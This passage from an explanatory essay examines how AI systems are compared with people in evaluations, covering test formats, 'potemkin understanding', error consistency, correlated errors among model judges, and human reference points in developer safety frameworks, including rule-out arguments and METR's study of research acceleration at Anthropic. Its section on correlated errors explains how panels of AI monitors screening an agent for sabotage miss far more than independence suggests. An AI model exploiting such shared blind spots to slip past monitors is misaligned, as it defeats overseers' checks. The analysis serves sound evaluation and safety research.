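The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, although the effect was not statistically significant for one of the four kinds of problem. It also shrank as one model, OLMo 7B, was trained, so the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier.

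Part of the gap on the reasoning problems could come from guessing. A model with no ability will pick the right answer from two options half the time, but will almost never write it by luck. An easier format can therefore inflate a weak model's score as well as reveal a hidden ability. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because guessing yields 50% in both versions.

Today's leading models are far larger than the ones Hu and Frank tested and are trained to follow instructions, so asking them a plain question about grammar probably hurts their performance very little. Hu and Frank's method is also hard to apply to them because it requires probabilities that companies often don't release.

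### People with training and models without it

A comparison can also mislead when people and models are prepared differently. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over nested sentences such as "The dog that the cats that the man feeds chase barks", where the reader must match "barks" with "dog" across two other clauses. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled the hardest of these better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences.

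In 2023, Lampinen gave models a few worked examples in the prompt, as a rough equivalent of the training the human participants had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been tested on. The original result had underestimated the models because the test measured familiarity with the task as well as grammar.

The same mistake can favour AI. If a developer refines a prompt for weeks and then compares the model with people who see the instructions once, the people face the extra demand. Exactly equal preparation is probably impossible, since a few examples in a prompt are not equivalent to a training session. A tester can at least give both sides examples and practice, and report the scores with and without them.

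### Should a competent system cope with clutter?

One might object that all this just excuses the models' failures. Real work involves long, badly organised files with misleading passages, and anyone who truly understood a problem would still understand it with the sentences in a different order. On this view, a model that fails on messy input never had the ability and had only learned a habit that worked on tidy questions.

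Whether the objection succeeds depends on the claim the tester wants to make. If the claim is that a model can do a kind of reasoning at all, success on a clean input is good evidence for it, provided the model hasn't memorised the answer. Failure on a messy input is weak evidence against it. For example, Du and colleagues found that Mistral 7B solved 35.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when the input also contained 26,250 tokens of essays. It solved 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant facts and then worked from that copy alone, so it could do much more of the mathematics than the first score suggests.

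The objection is right if the claim is that a company can rely on the model in daily use. When an irrelevant chat history causes the model to mishandle a refund, the customer is no better off because the model would have handled a cleaner request. For this claim, the usual tidy benchmark overestimates the system, and Lee and colleagues' noisy versions are the better test, as long as their noise resembles what users send. A developer can also improve dependability without improving the model, by removing duplicates and contradictions from the input before the model reads it.

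Some clutter belongs in a test because handling it is part of the ability being measured. Finding the two relevant pages among thousands is much of a litigator's job, so a test of legal work that supplied only those two pages would overestimate an AI system. But a test of whether the system can apply a particular statute to a set of facts should supply only the statute and the facts, since otherwise a failure to find them would look like a failure of legal reasoning.

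## Do AI systems make mistakes where people would?

An exam covers only a small part of its subject, so examiners choose questions that expose the mistakes people usually make. Suppose some children think the decimal with more digits is always larger, and others think the one with fewer digits is. The first group will say that 0.45 is larger than 0.6, and the second will say that 0.4 is larger than 0.62. If these are the only common mistakes, a teacher can ask about just these two pairs and conclude that a child who gets both right can compare decimals.

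Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out the reasoning behind such tests. It needs four premises:

1. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways.
2. Each of these misunderstandings produces a wrong answer to at least one question on the test.
3. The test-taker applies one understanding of the concept consistently, on the test and elsewhere.
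4. Any misunderstanding the test-taker has is one that people also have.

Premises 1 and 2 concern people and the choice of questions, so they still hold if they held before the test-taker was replaced with an AI system. Premises 3 and 4 may not hold for an AI system. It might compare most decimals correctly but make a mistake when one of them looks like a date, such as 9.11. If children don't make this mistake, no teacher has written a question to catch it, and the system passes. The system might also use the right rule in one conversation and a wrong one in the next.

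Mancoridis and colleagues treat an understanding of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct one is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all those that people have. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of questions for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

In words, a person who gets every question in $S$ right must have understood the concept. An AI system has potemkin understanding if it gets every keystone question right but its $f$ still differs from $f^*$. (Potemkin villages were elaborate façades with nothing behind them.)

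Keystone questions are a valid test of AI systems if those systems misunderstand concepts in exactly the ways people do, or if the questions also happen to catch the misunderstandings peculiar to AI. A teacher who knew about the problem with dates could add a question to catch it. But teachers have had generations to learn how pupils go wrong, and nobody has a comparable list for language models. Without such a list, a narrower inference still holds: a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions of the same kind.

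### Defining a concept and then using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could also use it:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
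|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 55% | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 40% | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so after doubling, 100% means no better than guessing.

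In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A person with a mistaken idea of the scheme would have defended the word, so this looks more like a failure of premise 3 than a strange but stable misunderstanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models' answers were consistent by having each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate query which it had written. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

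In a more general test, models that had correctly answered a question from the MMLU exam wrote related questions, answered them and graded their own answers. The grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time overall and 33% of the time for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and the test misses cases where a model makes the same mistake in both. That seems too strong, because a mismatch can occur without a misunderstanding. Some of the answers were meant to be slightly wrong, and a model may accidentally write a right one and then grade it as right. A slip in arithmetic can also cause a mismatch.

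### Can people use what they can define?

The study has no human baseline. It assumes that a person who can define a haiku has understood haikus. A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students routinely memorise definitions to pass exams. The post also mocks the psychology examples, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled these examples, but it is often debatable whether a stranger's complaint shows a particular bias. The post is less convincing about the size of the effect, because it halves all three potemkin rates to undo a doubling that the study applied to only one. Even at the halved rates, its author doubts that people would fail so often.

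Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a stricter test in which a model got credit for understanding only if it also classified several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

There is also evidence that people break premise 3. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) recount in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people who can state the rule for even numbers often still mistake 798 for odd. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often missed that the soup wasn't on the stove. People averaged 71%. A second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so carelessness doesn't explain all the errors.

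People and models had similar patterns of errors, but the similarity was weaker for the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) scored well above the human average, and their results matched people's less closely than some weaker models' results did. Human errors may therefore be least useful for predicting the errors of the most accurate models.

Models' wrong answers can also resemble people's. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that models had got wrong. The largest model chose the students' most common wrong answer 59.3% of the time and the smallest 51.6%, whereas guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. This somewhat supports premise 4, though it concerns which wrong answer a model picks rather than which questions it gets wrong.

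A correct definition therefore seems to be weak evidence that a model can use a concept, as the potemkin study claims, but the study doesn't show how much weaker this evidence is for a model than for a person. It tested models from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models.

### Error consistency

Comparing the errors of two test-takers takes more than counting the questions on which both fail, because two good test-takers will agree on most questions by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which is agreement beyond what the two accuracies imply. If the test-takers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, both are right with probability $p_1p_2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The expected agreement is the sum:

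$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which they actually agree (both right or both wrong), error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two test-takers each get 80 out of 100 questions right. Then $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$, and everything depends on how many of their 20 mistakes they share:

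| Questions both get wrong | Questions on which they agree | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

A $\kappa$ above zero doesn't prove that two test-takers think alike, because some questions are harder for everyone. A low $\kappa$ can also be misleading when accuracies differ. If a model scores 95% and a person 60%, $\kappa$ can't exceed about 0.15, even if the person makes every mistake the model makes.

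Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition, using pictures in which the shape of one object had the texture of another. The average $\kappa$ between two people was 0.33. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard neural network, it was 0.07. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system did no better against people, but its $\kappa$ with ResNet-50 was 0.71, so the two networks failed on largely the same pictures. (For scale, *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports values of 0.64 to 0.96 between repeated runs of the same model on a path-tracing task.)

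Those networks are old, and models that describe images have since become more like people. But *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) finds that one kind of error remains significant in the newer models it tests, and that these models sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do.

Error consistency does not account for which wrong answer each test-taker gives. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces CAPA, a version for multiple-choice questions. CAPA uses the same formula but replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the probability that the two models would choose the same option, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option, and adjusts $c_{\text{exp}}$ to match. Two models that narrowly prefer different options, by 51% to 49%, then count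 as similar instead of opposite.

### Models that share mistakes

Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare 130 openly available models from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking at questions that two models had both got wrong. On those questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% of the time on another with 349 models, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but accurate models had similar errors even without these links.

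Random guessing is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because a tempting wrong answer attracts both people and models. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters to someone who relies on several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

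Correlated errors weaken a common safety measure, in which several models check another model's work. Suppose three models screen an agent's actions for sabotage and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss 1 harmful action in 1,000. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the beta-binomial model used earlier for repeated runs gives about 38 in 1,000. A developer who assumes independence would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of nearly 40.

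A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two other studies used larger panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its judges were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product descriptions. The formula for the value of repeated runs also converts these panels into an equivalent number of independent judges:

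| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

These equivalents describe how much independent evidence a panel provides, but not how often its majority is right. Independence is of limited use when the judges who add it are often wrong. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small open models with six leading ones, the panel was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

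Choosing a checker from another company may not help much either. In the same study, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. A different model can still expose many more errors than a second try by the same one. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), where models had to click on the right item, a second call to GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while a different model exposed 14.

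A model used as a judge will mark another model's mistakes as correct if it makes the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade free-text answers without an answer key. It judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had a key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge reversed their order.

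AI systems and people make different errors, which makes exams less informative about AI but makes human review more useful. A human reviewer who can do the task is more likely to notice a mistake that all the models make. But this benefit shrinks if models' errors become more like people's, or if the work becomes too hard for people to check.

### How people judge an AI from a few answers

People who use an AI system see it answer some questions and guess from those answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

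People's inferences about what a model can do can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user gives the first model only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, the same user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, and it gets a third of them wrong.

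Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match eight real models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when users would rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but worst when they required 99% because mistakes were serious. At the 99% threshold, though, the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best match, and the expectations came from a statistical model fitted to the survey. This is weak evidence that larger models mislead people more, and all eight models are now obsolete.

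Better evidence supports the finding that people misjudge AI. MIT's news article *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes a study in which participants were good at predicting whether a person who had answered one question correctly would also answer a related one correctly, but much worse at predicting this for a language model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found the same gap when people predicted choices in decision problems. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) attribute part of this misjudgment to people assuming that tasks they find hard are also hard for AI.

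Experience may correct these beliefs only slowly. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports from controlled simulations that users form a single impression of an AI and carry it from one task to the next. A single impression misleads users when an AI is much better at some tasks than others, and readers of benchmark results are likely to make the same mistake when they hear that a model has passed a law exam.

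### Different failures behind the same 90%

Suppose a company receives 1,000 customer questions, 100 of them about refunds, and compares three assistants that each answer 900 correctly. A manager has time to review 200 answers and corrects any mistakes among them. An experienced manager would review the 200 hardest questions, since people usually make their mistakes on hard questions. Suppose also that refund questions are as likely to be hard as any others.

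| Assistant | Where its 100 mistakes are | Mistakes left after reviewing the 200 hardest | Mistakes left after the best possible choice of topic or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The hardest questions | 0 | 0 |
| System A | Every question about refunds | 80 | 0 |
| System B | Spread evenly over topics and difficulty, depending on small details of wording | 80 | 80 |

System A is as safe as the person once somebody discovers its problem with refunds, but nobody could tell from its score of 90% that the problem exists. System B's mistakes follow no pattern that a manager could use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies from task to task in ways that users can't easily work out.

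Replacing one system with another also requires further tests, even if their scores are equal. If two systems are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent ($\kappa = 0$), one is right and the other wrong on 18% of questions. A company that switched from one to the other would see no change in its benchmark score, but 90 of every 1,000 customers would get a wrong answer to a question the old system had answered correctly. With a $\kappa$ of 0.5, the number would be 45.

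## How do comparisons with people shape judgements of AI danger?

Misjudging whether a model can help someone build a weapon could do far more harm than misjudging where an assistant will fail when customers ask about refunds. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks to deal with such risks in advance. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer plans stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds refer to what people can do.

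The table lists the main human reference points in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, in force since July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 version). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

| Developer and area | An AI system reaches the threshold if it can |
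|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
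| OpenAI, AI research, "High" | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, AI research, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at a comparable cost |

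These comparisons need different kinds of evidence. Finding out whether AI helps novices requires an experiment with novices, and whether it can replace a specialist requires tests of the specialist's work. A claim about the pace of progress requires records of how fast a company improved its models before and after AI began to help.

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times. In March 2025 it had one level for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically speeding up progress. Version 3.0, from February 2026, mentioned compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. The current text gives the example of a normal year that triples both computing and efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double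 that pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

The July revision settled another ambiguity. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as met, because the trend might continue without accelerating. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

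### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached a goal it set the previous autumn, an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines the intern as working on clearly specified problems assigned by people, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI supported the claim with records of how its staff use agents. In mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio does not measure how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning was a very small part of what the agents wrote.

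The definition sets no success rate, so it is unclear what evidence would have shown that OpenAI had missed its goal. The title "intern" also suggests more than the definition covers, since a company expects an intern to learn over the summer and notice when a result looks odd. However, an AI system can run as dozens of copies through the night, which no intern can do.

Job titles are also a poor guide to how close an AI system is to a threshold. People usually master junior work before senior work, but an AI system with uneven abilities might do some of a mid-career engineer's work before it can do all of an intern's. An AI "intern" is therefore not necessarily well short of OpenAI's High threshold, which refers to a mid-career engineer.

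A 2026 critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist", although AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also says that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. Independent testing would help, but testers would still need a definition of the term.

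### The rule-out argument

A developer can't ask a model to start an epidemic and see whether it succeeds. To show that a model is still safely below a threshold, developers therefore often use easier tasks and argue as follows:

1. The dangerous task is harder than the tasks in the test.
2. The model fails the tasks in the test.
3. A model that fails easier tasks also fails harder ones.
4. The model therefore can't do the dangerous task.

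The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds.

In the first step, "harder" usually means harder for people, because nobody has measured how hard the dangerous task is for AI. In the third step, it has to mean harder for AI. The argument therefore works only if tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for people and AI. This is true of METR's software tasks, but much less true of office work or tasks done through a graphical interface.

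Failure at an easier task most reliably shows that an agent can't do a dangerous one when the easier task is a necessary part of it. If an attack requires finding a flaw in a certain program, an agent that can't find the flaw can't carry out the attack, regardless of which tasks people find difficult. This doesn't hold if there is a way around the missing step, such as having a person or another tool do it. The tester also has to give the agent a large enough token budget, since failure with a small one may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

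A wide margin can help as well. Suppose a task's difficulty for AI equals its difficulty for people plus a random deviation, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A tester uses enough test tasks for their deviations to average out. If a dangerous plan is $m\sigma$ harder than the average test task for people, the chance that it is actually easier than that for AI is $\Phi(-m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker may have many possible plans and needs only one to work. With $n$ plans whose deviations are independent, the chance that at least one is easier for AI than the average test task is

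$$1-\left(1-\Phi(-m)\right)^n$$

| Margin in human difficulty | One plan | At least one of 20 plans |
|---|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ | 16% | 97% |
| $2\sigma$ | 2.3% | 37% |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.13% | 2.7% |

A margin that seems large enough for a single plan can therefore be too small for a whole category of harm. To use the formula, a tester would also have to estimate $\sigma$ from AI results on similar tasks, and the deviations on dangerous tasks could be larger than on those.

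Developers have found it harder to rule out dangerous abilities as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic based its judgement partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

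METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to try next. An AI that did all the coding almost instantly would let the researcher finish twice as many projects. A tester who asked whether the AI could replace the researcher would correctly answer no, but would miss that the AI had doubled the researcher's output.

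A developer can take precautions because it has failed to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyber capabilities. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and then restricted Astra to more secure research environments. This seems the right response, because a developer that waited for proof of danger would still be relying on a rule-out argument that had failed.

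When a developer rules out a danger, outside checks often depend on the developer's own data. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access.

### A broken signature scheme

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

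Cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make the attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

A flaw that experts had missed for two years is very hard to find by human standards. Mythos Preview found it while still failing some much easier tasks, so a tester who had argued from those failures that the model couldn't find the flaw would have been wrong. This is a clear counterexample to the third step of the rule-out argument, at least in a field where a model can check its own ideas by calculation.

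The 60 hours and the two years don't measure the same thing, though. Nobody recorded how many hours the reviewers spent, or whether any of them pursued this line of attack. The researcher who worked with the model may also have contributed a lot. And a single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

The result is mainly relevant to thresholds like Anthropic's for novel weapons, which concern work that otherwise needs a rare specialist. It is weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview would help a novice, who might not have known which scheme to examine or how to recognise a real flaw. It also doesn't show that the model could attack a system in use, since nobody had deployed HAWK.

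### A trial with 153 novices

However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

A trial like this suits a threshold about novices better than an exam does, because high scores on human exams can overstate how much a model would help a novice. People who know a lot about laboratory methods have usually worked in a laboratory, so when a model outscores experts on written questions about those methods, a tester might conclude that a novice with the model could now do what an expert does. But the model has the knowledge without the practice, and the novice still has to ask the right questions, follow the answers and handle the equipment.

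But a trial of 153 people could find no significant difference in a rare outcome even if AI doubled the risk. Suppose 5% of novices would complete all the tasks unaided, and 10% would with AI help. If the participants were split about equally, one would expect about 4 successes in the unaided group and 8 in the AI group, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, though it is good evidence about what the tested models added. A laboratory study takes months to plan, run and analyse, and developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results appear. The tasks covered only part of what someone would need to do to cause harm, so even a large benefit would not have shown that novices could make a weapon.

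### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

Testers who worry that AI speeds up AI research can measure the speed of that research directly instead of comparing AI with a researcher. METR attempted this in its study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

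The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the composite benchmark score ECI. METR found that the scores of successive models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its analysis included models that Anthropic never released, and METR could date them by when most employees gained access.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumed task difficulty was distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Saying that progress has doubled requires assuming that a ten-point gain means the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

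The estimate also depended on which models were included. It fell to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

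Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the speedup. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, but thought other factors played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI provides 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

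In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher average estimate, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to a conclusion, but not what had been redacted. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

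The redactions affect the forecast as well as the estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so readers have to take METR's conclusion on trust.

A gap between Anthropic's public and private reports gives outsiders some reason to want more information. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic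 risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

#### Whether the threshold had been met

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's study, argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. (Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the study and had not seen the redacted material.) On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the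 other the direction of the company's research.

METR's figure of about 2 compares the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that slow progress at Anthropic during part of that period could make the later increase look larger. Anthropic's threshold is stricter because it requires double the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so METR's figure doesn't by itself show whether the threshold has been met.

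METR's approach still gives much better evidence of acceleration than comparing AI with an entry-level researcher. It doesn't assume that AI must do the same work as a person before AI can change the pace of research, and it accounts for the delays that AI can't remove. But AECI consists of tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to less well-defined parts of research. A change in pace also shows up only after several models, by which time the acceleration has already begun.

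### Sudden jumps between models

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

A test gives early warning only if abilities grow in small enough steps. Suppose a dangerous task requires a time horizon eight times as long as the current model's. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, developers have almost 11 months, and probably several rounds of tests, before a model can do the task. But if the next model's horizon for that kind of work is ten times as long, developers will first detect the danger in a model that can already do the task.

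Smooth progress on a composite score such as AECI is little reassurance that a dangerous ability won't appear suddenly. If a hundred separate abilities each appear suddenly but at different times, their average still rises smoothly, and any one of them could be the dangerous one.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its case about misaligned models.

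Intermediate thresholds based on people have a similar weakness. A developer might expect a model to match an entry-level researcher, then a mid-career engineer, then a leading scientist, and plan to prepare for each stage when the model reaches the one before. This works only if AI gains abilities in the same order as people do over a career. A model could become superhuman at one dangerous part of a scientist's work while still failing at parts of an entry-level job, and the developer would get no warning because the model would not have reached the first threshold.

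### The developers' case for human reference points

Developers still have good reasons to define danger in human terms. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to rare specialists because a shortage of them is currently the main barrier to making these weapons. A model that could do their work would remove that barrier even if it worked nothing like a person, so the comparison does not assume that AI resembles people.

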